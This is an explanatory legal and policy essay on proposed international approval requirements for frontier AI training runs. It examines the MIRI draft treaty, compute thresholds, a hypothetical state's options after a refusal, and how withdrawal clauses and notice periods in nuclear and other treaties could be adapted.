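# National emergency overrides and withdrawal from international AI approval requirements

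## What dual-key approval is and what a state can do after a refusal

Dual-key approval is a proposed rule for advanced artificial intelligence. A developer may start a frontier training run, one at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted, only if both the national regulator and an international body approve it. The usual argument for requiring international approval is that a regulator whose country fears falling behind other states will be tempted to approve risky runs. If the international body refuses a run that the government wants, the government must choose whether to accept the refusal, leave the agreement or go ahead anyway.

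No binding international approval requirement of this kind is in force. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, which the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control, while Donald Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para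 manter a IA*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this gives a foreign government or an international body a say over anyone's training run, so evidence on what would happen after a refusal has to come from draft agreements, formal models and treaties on other subjects.

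### Training runs and compute thresholds

Developers train an AI model by running calculations that adjust its internal parameters until it performs well. The total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Frontier training runs last months, and Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt them, once or twice a year each.

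A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is subject to extra duties. Regulators would do better to target dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may be able to steal it. Compute is a workable substitute because developers can estimate it before training and it depends on scarce hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

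*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares compute thresholds, which vary a great deal. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI required reports above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵.

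All of these are rough proxies. Even after training, tests cannot certify a model as safe, a point for which Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute. A body that refuses a training run before it starts has even less evidence. Most refusals would therefore be judgements about a system that does not yet exist, and a government that dislikes a refusal should easily find experts who disagree with it.

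### Where the second key sits

Proposals that sound alike apply the international veto to different things. Under Belfield's proposal, national regulators would approve individual runs, much as they approve rocket launches or high-risk biological experiments. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. The import ban would penalize inadequate regulation, but each run would need only national approval. Scholefield and colleagues recommend an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable, which is closer to a power to halt work than a requirement for prior approval.

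The most detailed draft, and the one closest to a real second key, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, and contains fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

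Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General with a four-year term, would track chips, review declared runs, maintain a list of permitted training techniques and propose changes to the technical rules. The Executive Council above it would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The Council would appoint the Director-General and could recall them. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the Technical Body.

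The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval before the start, monitoring during the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a run in the monitored band, the state must hand over the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the Technical Body supervised access to the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the facility, and both must approve in writing before training can start. Either can withhold approval or demand changes. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds something worrying.

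This form of dual control is unusual because a country's own regulator holds a key only if that country is the United States or China. Foreign officials would hold both keys to a run in Brazil or France, and a Chinese official alone could stop a run in the United States.

The draft is chiefly a halt, with monitored exceptions below the ceiling, rather than a general licensing scheme. GPT-4 exceeded that ceiling about twentyfold, and DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeded it by a smaller margin. The Technical Body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations, subject to the Council's veto, but a company that wanted to train an ordinary frontier model would have no approval to apply for. Anyone who borrows the draft's machinery for a true approval regime would be using a design meant for small runs, where a refusal does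 the applicant relatively little harm.

*Article IV*, another version of the training article, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to a licence. It uses the same thresholds but gives the decision to a single agency, and a run counts as approved if the agency has not responded after 30 days. But the agency can extend this period any number of times, and a state's remedy is to appeal against excessive delay to the Director or the Executive Council. MIRI's text sets no deadline for the inspectors, so silence there works as a refusal. Drafters of an approval rule have to decide early whether endless extension counts as a refusal, because if it does not, an international body can block a run indefinitely without triggering the provisions on refusals.

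### State A

In a hypothetical case, State A belongs to an agreement that, unlike MIRI's, licenses frontier training runs. One of its companies wants to train a model for 100 days on a declared cluster, a group of chips whose location and size the international body already knows. A's regulator approves the run, but the international body refuses it. A's government replies that it cannot wait because a rival, State B, is about to overtake it.

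The claim has some basis. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If A's lead over B is about that long, a few months of argument after a refusal could use up most of it. They also write that leaders in A's position may have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of wrecking the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

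But the remedy depends on B's situation. A country "about to overtake" A might be a member that is cheating, a member whose own runs the international body has approved, or a country that never joined. A has an obvious interest in leaving this vague.

Breakout time is how long a state needs to finish the run after deciding to defy the refusal. A's is little more than 100 days because its chips are already in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any agreement that lets existing chips survive has this weakness. They note that if the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

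### Six routes after a refusal

A has six options. Any act by which it lets the refused run go ahead, lawful or not, is an override.

| Route | Is A still a member? | Is it lawful? | When do others learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or seek review | Yes | Yes | At once |
| Invoke an emergency exception | Yes | Yes, if the treaty has one and A meets its conditions | When A notifies them, if the treaty requires that; otherwise perhaps only when the run starts |
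| Withdraw with notice | Until the notice period ends | Leaving is lawful if A follows the clause; the run is unlawful until the exit takes effect | On the day of the notice |
| Suspend participation | Yes, on paper | Only where the treaty or general treaty law permits it | On the announcement, or when inspectors lose access |
| Breach openly | Yes, unless the treaty provides for expulsion | No | On the first day of the run, or earlier |
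| Breach secretly | Yes | No | After weeks or months, or never |

If A complies, it might still get approval for a smaller or altered run, because the MIRI draft lets an inspector ask for changes instead of blocking a run. Overturning a flat refusal looks much harder. The draft's training article has no appeal process. Its dispute article lets any state raise a concern about how others apply the agreement and take it to the Executive Council if the reply doesn't satisfy that state. But the Council acts by consensus, so the country whose inspector refused the run could also block the reversal.

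A's better move may be to complain about B. Under the same dispute process, B would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council agreed to an inspection, B would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. This could settle whether B is cheating in about a week. Complaining does not help if B never joined, and it probably does not help if B sits on the Council, since B could then veto the inspection.

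An emergency exception is a treaty term that lets a party suspend a duty temporarily while remaining a member. A would presumably prefer this route, because it would keep its seat, its access to information about B and its claim to be acting lawfully. But A can use it only if the treaty text provides for it. MIRI's draft has no such exception in its articles on training, disputes and withdrawal. The draft's emergency powers serve other purposes. The Director-General can change thresholds for thirty days without waiting for the Council, and a state can move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards.

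Withdrawal is the formal way to leave a treaty, and the one North Korea claimed to use when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It ends a state's future duties only after a notice period. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so if A started its 100-day run on the day it gave notice, it would finish more than eight months before it was free to begin. A state in a hurry can therefore announce a lawful exit and breach the treaty at the same time, and the announcement may make the breach look more respectable than it is.

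If A suspends its participation, it stops carrying out some or all of its duties without leaving. It might bar inspectors and stop filing reports while still attending meetings. Unlike a state using an emergency exception, A relies on no term written for the purpose, and its legal footing will often be doubtful. Other states would learn of the suspension quickly, but they might not learn whether the run has started, because inspectors would no longer have access to the building. This could go on for weeks, and B would probably assume that the run had started.

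An open breach is the simplest case. A starts the run on the declared cluster, perhaps with inspectors present, and dares the others to respond. Scher and colleagues say that their verification methods do not prevent this and that the coalition would have to rely on enforcement. Their draft presumes that any AI development exceeding the training limits without the Technical Body's authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. This could expose A to "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The other states would have about 100 days to decide what to do.

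A secret breach gives them less time, or none, but it suits A's stated purpose badly. Others are already watching the declared cluster, so A would have to disguise the training there as permitted work or use chips it never declared. Hiding chips gets harder with scale. Suppose the run needs 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's figures imply that 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so finishing in 100 days would require nearly 12,000 of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to around 10,000 such chips and are unsure about 1,000. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than three years. A would therefore have to choose between speed and reasonable odds of secrecy, and a government that says its rival is about to overtake it needs speed by its own account.

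## Writing the withdrawal clause

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of the agreements she sampled, but emergency exceptions, which she calls escape clauses, in only 19 per cent. The drafters of an AI approval treaty could still omit a withdrawal clause, hoping that a state with no lawful exit will stay and accept a refusal of approval.

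### If the treaty has no clause

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties applies. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a state to leave a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no exit provision cannot leave on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes this as a rebuttable presumption against exit. He writes that lawyers still dispute whether the presumption reflects customary law and what evidence is enough to rebut it.

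Article 54 would be little help to State A, because every other member would have to agree, possibly including B. Under Article 56, State A could argue that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, since states usually keep that right in arms control treaties. It could also argue that a sovereign state may always leave. Soviet negotiators took that view during the talks on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. The other members would reply that the drafters knew all this and left out a withdrawal clause on purpose. Their reply seems stronger, especially if the records show that the drafters rejected a proposed clause.

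A could also invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. It would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests one likely case, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But this is hard to call unforeseen, since people who write about such agreements, including Finke, already plan for it. A's duty would also be unchanged, even if it had become much more burdensome. A refusal of approval is an even weaker ground, since the parties created a body whose job includes refusing.

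If B is a member and has committed a serious breach, A may be entitled to suspend the treaty or end it, though Helfer notes that elaborate rules limit this right to prevent cycles of breach and counter-breach. Under a silent treaty, A therefore has some lawful response to a cheating member but almost none to an outsider.

States under enough pressure leave even treaties that don't mention withdrawal. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. Helfer found that such states rejoined within a few years, accepted the organisation's view that they had only stopped taking part, and often paid some of the dues they had missed. After Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, the United States successfully proposed an amendment allowing withdrawal. Helfer takes this pattern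 as a sign that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

This history is less reassuring for an AI treaty than it looks. The World Health Organization could take back members that had changed little since they left, but State A would return with the model, and it needs to be away for only 100 days to do so.

### Reasons to offer an exit, and reasons not to

An exit right works as insurance. A government that can leave if the bargain turns out badly risks less by joining, so Helfer expects an exit clause to lead more states to ratify a treaty and perhaps to accept deeper commitments. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, tie this benefit to long notice. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, report their argument that withdrawal provisions should weaken the temptation to free-ride, especially when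 notice is long. Each member can then leave, but not overnight. Peacock et al. apply this argument to environmental treaties. One year of free-riding rarely decides anything under those treaties, but a single training run might under an AI treaty.

The nuclear treaties provide some direct evidence that exit clauses attract members. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that American negotiators wanted a right to withdraw from the test ban because they needed the Senate's consent, and some senators might have insisted on being free to resume testing if China began. Nielsen and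 Simpson describe the NPT's own exit clause as partly a concession to Italy and West Germany, which did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for an unpredictable future while the nuclear powers kept theirs.

Easy exits also have drawbacks. States may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in the agreement. In an AI treaty, those partners would presumably keep their chips and engineers ready. Helfer adds that a restrictive clause can screen out states that were never serious about complying. But if the clause is too restrictive, negotiators may get no treaty, or one that its members break when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

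Finke weighs the choice for an agreement that caps training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some non-members have a smaller but real capacity to develop frontier AI, and that members cannot physically stop one another's training runs. He then rates the accuracy and verifiability of various conditions for loosening or ending the limits. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the dangers have really been dealt with, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met.

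| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He rates having no condition low on precedent in his text, but not in his table. By the table alone, a withdrawal right scores better than having no condition only on sovereignty.

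He still recommends a withdrawal clause, alongside a five-year term that the parties may extend. He reasons that an outsider might realistically build frontier AI, and that a member is more likely to cheat if it feels trapped. If no outsider could build it, he would leave the clause out. In support, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the controversial use of withdrawal clauses in other treaties.

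The naval treaty is an odd choice of evidence. Finke reports that any party could end it after a minimum term of about 14 years by giving notice, without a reason, and that several parties had violated its letter or spirit before Japan gave notice. At most, it supports barring withdrawal for the first years. Finke's condition still makes sense, because a treaty with no withdrawal clause leaves A without a lawful response to an outsider's progress. But the standard wording, which he adopts, covers many other cases too.

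### The supreme-interests formula

The standard wording is a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its most important interests. The best-known version, Article X of the 1968 NPT, takes its core wording from the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Britain and the United States had first proposed a much more specific clause, which listed the events that would justify leaving: another party had broken the treaty, a state outside it had tested a weapon in a way that threatened the leaver's security, or someone had set off an explosion that nobody could attribute. A state that wanted to leave could ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted a general formula based on sovereignty and nothing that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on general wording and dropped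 the conference.

The phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty" reflects a Soviet concern that a withdrawal clause without it would suggest that a state had a right to leave only on the listed terms. The phrase presents withdrawal as a right each party already has, which makes it harder to argue that others must approve.

The phrase "if it decides" leaves the decision to the withdrawing party. Nielsen and Simpson cite a modest qualification from the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, that the party has discretion but needs some grounds, because it must also state the events behind its withdrawal.

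The treaty does not define "extraordinary events" because the two superpowers thought it undesirable to fix the boundaries in advance. American officials gave examples, mainly violations by other parties, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. Rusk's examples fit only loosely with the next requirement, that the events be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", since NATO could dissolve without anyone acquiring a nuclear weapon. In the test ban treaty, these words had been a discreet way to include Chinese tests among the grounds for withdrawal.

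The events must "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The tense matters for a state that fears being overtaken, because the harm it fears has not happened yet. Brazil proposed also covering circumstances that might arise and affect those interests, and Nigeria proposed covering events likely to jeopardise "national" interests, but both changes were rejected. Nigeria also wanted a ground for cases where another state's failure to join threatened the regional balance of power, but Canada objected that this could delay ratification. Even without Brazil's change, a government can still argue that a future harm jeopardises its interests today.

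Under the test ban, a withdrawing state had to notify only the other parties. The NPT's drafters also required notice to the UN Security Council and a statement of the events that the state "regards as having jeopardized" its interests. Brazil objected that the Council should have no role in the procedure for leaving a treaty, and Romania wanted to delete the statement. The American delegate answered that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said that it would help the Council to hear the reasons directly from the state concerned.

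Later drafters mostly copied the result:

| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Statement of reasons | Who receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Extraordinary events | No | All other parties |
| NPT (1968) | Extraordinary events | Yes | All other parties and the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | Yes | The other party |
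| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | Yes | All other parties and the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Extraordinary events | Yes | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council |
| New START (2010) | Extraordinary events | Yes | The other party |

In all six, the events must relate to the treaty's subject, and the withdrawing state decides whether they have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest model for an AI treaty with its own international body, because a withdrawing state must also notify the convention's own body. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) unusually prevents a state that is party to an armed conflict from completing its withdrawal until the conflict ends. This keeps states bound when they are most tempted to leave,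 which may help explain why no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty.

### Who judges the reasons

A clause is self-judging if the state that invokes it decides for itself whether the conditions are met. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that Article X is almost entirely self-judging. It gives the right to withdraw to "each party", which "decides" for itself and reports the events it "regards" as dangerous. The only limit he accepts is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which here means the withdrawing state must be sincere and not use a pretext. Other states and the Security Council may criticise its reasons but cannot overrule them.

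In 1972 the lawyer Abram Chayes read the ABM Treaty's clause the same way Joyner does, and the United States accepted in a 2007 working paper that nothing in the NPT could stop a withdrawal whose reasons others found frivolous. The issue arose again on 28 March 2026, when Malek Shariati, an Iranian member of parliament, introduced a bill to leave the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.

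Joyner also relies on the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush complained that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to develop defences against terrorist and rogue-state missiles. He named no particular event, yet no state challenged the withdrawal as legally invalid. Russia's silence is weaker evidence of the withdrawal's validity than it seems, since Bunn and Timerbaev think a new arms treaty signed in 2002 was probably part of what the United States gave Russia in return.

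Bunn and Timerbaev call the right to leave the NPT "qualified". They argue that the drafters set a high standard for withdrawal and required a written statement of reasons so that others could judge whether the reasons met it. In their view, North Korea's complaints about a military exercise and biased inspectors did not meet that standard, because neither was an extraordinary event related to nuclear proliferation. They also quote Egypt's statement that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". But Egypt said this in March 1966, more than a year before the superpowers tabled their joint text, so it is weak evidence of what delegates thought that text meant.

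The better argument for limiting withdrawal concerns the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, the Council can act against threats to peace, and Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, agree that the required notice of withdrawal was meant to give it that chance. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council could delay or prevent a dangerous withdrawal. This fits most of what Joyner says about the text of Article X, since the Council's power comes from the Charter and would exist however good the withdrawing state's reasons were. American policy in 2005 combined the two ideas. Sally Horn, a State Department official, said that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right" but that the parties should make clear "that consequences will flow" from it (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

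Joyner has the better argument about the wording. A drafter who wants outside review has to write it into the clause, because most attempts to infer it from a clause containing "if it decides" will fail. An AI treaty also cannot rely on the Security Council to judge withdrawals, because State A would most likely be the United States or China, and each can veto any action against itself.

A smaller dispute is whether a defective notice of withdrawal still takes effect. Joyner follows Masahiko Asada, who compares the notice rules to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, and nobody concludes that they were not defending themselves. On this view, a state that skips the formalities has still left the treaty and owes some reparation at most. Helfer, writing about exits in general, takes the opposite view that an attempt which does not meet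 the treaty's conditions is ineffective and leaves the state a member in breach. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, says that the NPT stops binding a withdrawing state once it has met the procedural requirements "fully". A sentence in the withdrawal clause stating whether a defective notice takes effect would settle the question.

### Two clauses for State A

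A loose clause for A's treaty might follow the standard formula:

> Any Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to advanced AI have jeopardised its supreme interests. It shall notify the other Parties and the international body in advance and state the events it relies on.

A strict clause might return to the approach that Britain and the United States tried in 1963. The numbers here are placeholders:

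> A Party may withdraw only if (a) a State outside this Agreement has started a training run above the licensing threshold, or has assembled enough chips to finish one within twelve months; or (b) another Party has started such a run without approval and the international body has failed to stop it within thirty days of a complaint. A Party may not withdraw because an application was refused or delayed, or because another Party has made progress through approved runs. The notice of withdrawal shall name the event and supply evidence. A standing panel of five experts shall decide within thirty days whether the event has occurred. If the panel does not decide in time, the event counts as established. Once the event is established, the withdrawing Party alone decides whether it endangers that Party's supreme interests. A notice that does not meet these conditions has no legal effect.

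The panel judges the facts and lets A judge its own national interest, which is about as much review as a major power might tolerate. The treaty's political council should not serve as the panel, because B might hold a veto there. The deadline in paragraph 3 prevents the panel from keeping A in the treaty by never answering.

| What has happened | Loose clause | Strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| The international body refuses A's run | Probably enough | Not a ground |
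| B is outside the treaty and has the chips for a frontier run | Enough | Enough if the panel accepts the evidence |
| B is a member and is training without approval | Enough | Enough if the body fails to stop B |
| B is a member and is catching up through approved runs | Probably enough | Not a ground |

Under the loose clause, the other members would say that a refusal is a normal part of how the treaty works. They could borrow the jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui's argument about North Korea that a state cannot treat conditions that existed when it joined as extraordinary events. A knew when it joined that the body could refuse. But A makes the decision, and the ABM case gives it a usable precedent, because Bush complained that the treaty prevented the United States from building something it considered essential. A would still be wiser to cite B's progress. That would sound less resentful, and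 A's statement could then give the refusal as the reason it can no longer respond within the treaty.

The strict clause rules that out, but A may know about B's chips only through spies or intercepted messages, and may prefer breaking the treaty to showing a panel how it knows. The panel could hear the evidence in secret, which would help if A trusted its members. Ratification may be a bigger obstacle. If American negotiators thought the Senate needed a right to withdraw from a ban on atmospheric testing, it is hard to see the Senate accepting an AI treaty under which five foreign experts could declare an American withdrawal void.

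If the strict clause can't be obtained, paragraph 2 is probably the part most worth saving. Added to the loose clause, it leaves A as the judge but requires A to cite a reason other than the refusal. The other members can then test that reason against the duty of good faith. Suppose A gives notice a week after the refusal and cites B's new data centre. The other members can ask when A learned about the data centre, and why it did not object until the body turned down A's own run.

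## Setting the notice period and the duties that outlast membership

A state that has given notice of withdrawal still has to obey the treaty and admit inspectors until the notice period ends. The drafters have to decide how long that period lasts and which duties the state keeps afterwards.

### What the time is for

The other members need time to find out what the leaver is doing, try to persuade it to stay and prepare a response in case they fail. The leaver may also change its mind, as North Korea did after first giving notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, and it refused. But North Korea then negotiated with the United States and took back its notice one day before it would have taken effect. The three-month notice period gave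 diplomats useful time to negotiate, though it did little to help the Council coerce North Korea.

The episode also exposed two gaps in the clause. North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during the notice period, and in 2003 it claimed that the days it had used in 1993 still counted, so it needed only one more. An AI treaty should therefore require inspections to continue throughout the notice period, and require a state that revokes its notice to serve the full period if it gives notice again.

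A notice period also gives rivals time to prepare. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country leaves to race for superintelligence, others might follow. If State B gives notice in the same week as State A, both become free to train at the same time, and each will presumably spend the notice period getting ready.

### What other treaties require

Most of the weapons treaties whose withdrawal wording an AI treaty might copy require about three months' notice to the other members. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires notice "three months in advance", according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Finke surveys several other agreements, and Scher and colleagues add the Outer Space Treaty.

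| Treaty | Notice period | Further limit on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three months | None |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | None |
| New START (2010) | Three months | None |
| START (1991) | Six months | None |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | No notice in the first year |
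| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Minimum term of about 14 years |

Finke's appendix wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months. The error matters to anyone using his survey as a guide to precedent, because the NPT is the treaty people will consult first.

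The NPT inherited its three-month notice period from a ban on atmospheric tests negotiated in 1963. Bunn and Timerbaev describe two important changes that the NPT's drafters made to the test ban's withdrawal clause, neither of which altered the length of notice. The precedent therefore shows what states have been willing to sign, but very little about how much time the other members need.

The nuclear ban treaty's rule on armed conflict would be hard to apply to an AI treaty. A major power with forces fighting abroad might have to stay in the treaty for years, and its enemy would have one more reason to keep the war going. A minimum term, as in the Paris Agreement, is easier to accept because everyone knows when it ends, but it does not address a refusal after that date.

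### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that caps training compute. He considers a member that sees a non-member, previously well behind, acquire enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begin to build a data centre for them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry and Finke's source for construction times, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the non-member could start.

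This leaves no margin, because the member has to learn about the site on the first day and give notice at once. If its intelligence services take six weeks to spot the construction, its withdrawal takes effect six weeks after the outsider could have begun training. Since Finke wants the members to stay ahead, four months is the maximum by his reasoning. He also assumes that construction times will not fall and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. With good chip tracking, they would detect that growth earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

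He places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those agreements require longer notice. Four months is still longer than the notice period in the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a country could build dangerous AI after it withdraws. During the notice period, the country must cooperate while the Technical Body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it cannot do so, and it must remove or disable its chips under their supervision. Article XV of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same terms but puts a single agency in charge.

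The two aims conflict because Finke assumes the withdrawing state is responding to a danger, while MIRI assumes that state is the danger. State A could easily be both, since it says B is about to overtake it, while everyone else sees a government about to train a model that the international body refused to approve.

A long notice period also sets back a state that obeys it. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If A had a lead of that size and waited out a four-month notice period, it would finish its 100-day run a little over seven months after giving notice. By then B might have matched A's existing models. With 12 months' notice, A would finish after more than 15 months. A government that sincerely feared being overtaken would find that very hard to accept, so the longer period makes the state that the notice rule is meant to restrain more tempted to ignore it.

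The drafters could set two notice periods. State A might be able to leave after 60 days if an independent panel found that an outsider was training above the threshold, and after 12 months otherwise. This would suit Finke's leaver without giving MIRI's leaver a quick exit. But the panel would come under a lot of pressure, since a favorable finding would let the state that asked for it leave ten months sooner.

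### State A's calendar

Suppose A's treaty copies the 90-day notice period of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other members need 30 days to verify what A is doing, 60 to decide on a response and 45 to carry it out. These illustrative figures add up to 135 days if each step waits for the one before.

If A obeys the clause, it starts training on day 90 and finishes on day 190. The others can act on day 135, with 55 days to spare. If A starts on the day it gives notice, it finishes on day 100, and the others are 35 days too late. Longer notice periods change only the first of these results:

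| Notice period | Run ends if A waits | Others' margin if A waits | Run ends if A starts at once | Others' margin if A starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 190 | 55 days | Day 100 | 35 days late |
| 120 days | Day 220 | 85 days | Day 100 | 35 days late |
| 180 days | Day 280 | 145 days | Day 100 | 35 days late |
| 365 days | Day 465 | 330 days | Day 100 | 35 days late |

A notice period therefore delays only a state that intends to respect it. Protection against a state that ignores it depends on whether that state's breakout time is longer than the time the others need to respond.

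The length of the notice period still has some legal importance. With 90 days' notice, A breaches the treaty for the first 90 days of the run and is outside it for the last ten, so it can claim that it completed the model when the treaty no longer bound it. Any notice period longer than the run removes that argument, because A is still a member throughout the training.

The others can also respond faster. If they debate while the inspectors are still checking, they can act on day 105, which is five days late. If they also prepare the response during the same 60 days, they can act on day 60, when A still has 40 days of training left. But they would have to start preparing sanctions or something stronger before anyone had confirmed a breach, and some will refuse.

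The 100-day figure is less certain than the others' timetable suggests, because the length of a run depends partly on how many chips the developer uses. A could finish in about 50 days with twice as many chips, or about 25 with four times as many. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because spreading the work over more chips reduces efficiency.

A could use the notice period to get those chips. Twelve months may be enough to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, based on the construction times Finke cites. If the notice period is long and hardware is not limited, A could leave the treaty with more chips than it had when it gave notice, and finish the refused run within weeks. This is a good reason to add a standstill rule, under which a state that has given notice may not install more chips or start new licensed runs.

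### What A still owes after leaving

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. But withdrawal does not cancel rights, obligations or legal situations that arose while the state was carrying out the treaty. If A trained a model for 90 days as a member, it remains responsible for those 90 days. The other members could demand reparation and might argue that A should delete the model. The treaty should specify whether A would have to do so, because Article 70 does not.

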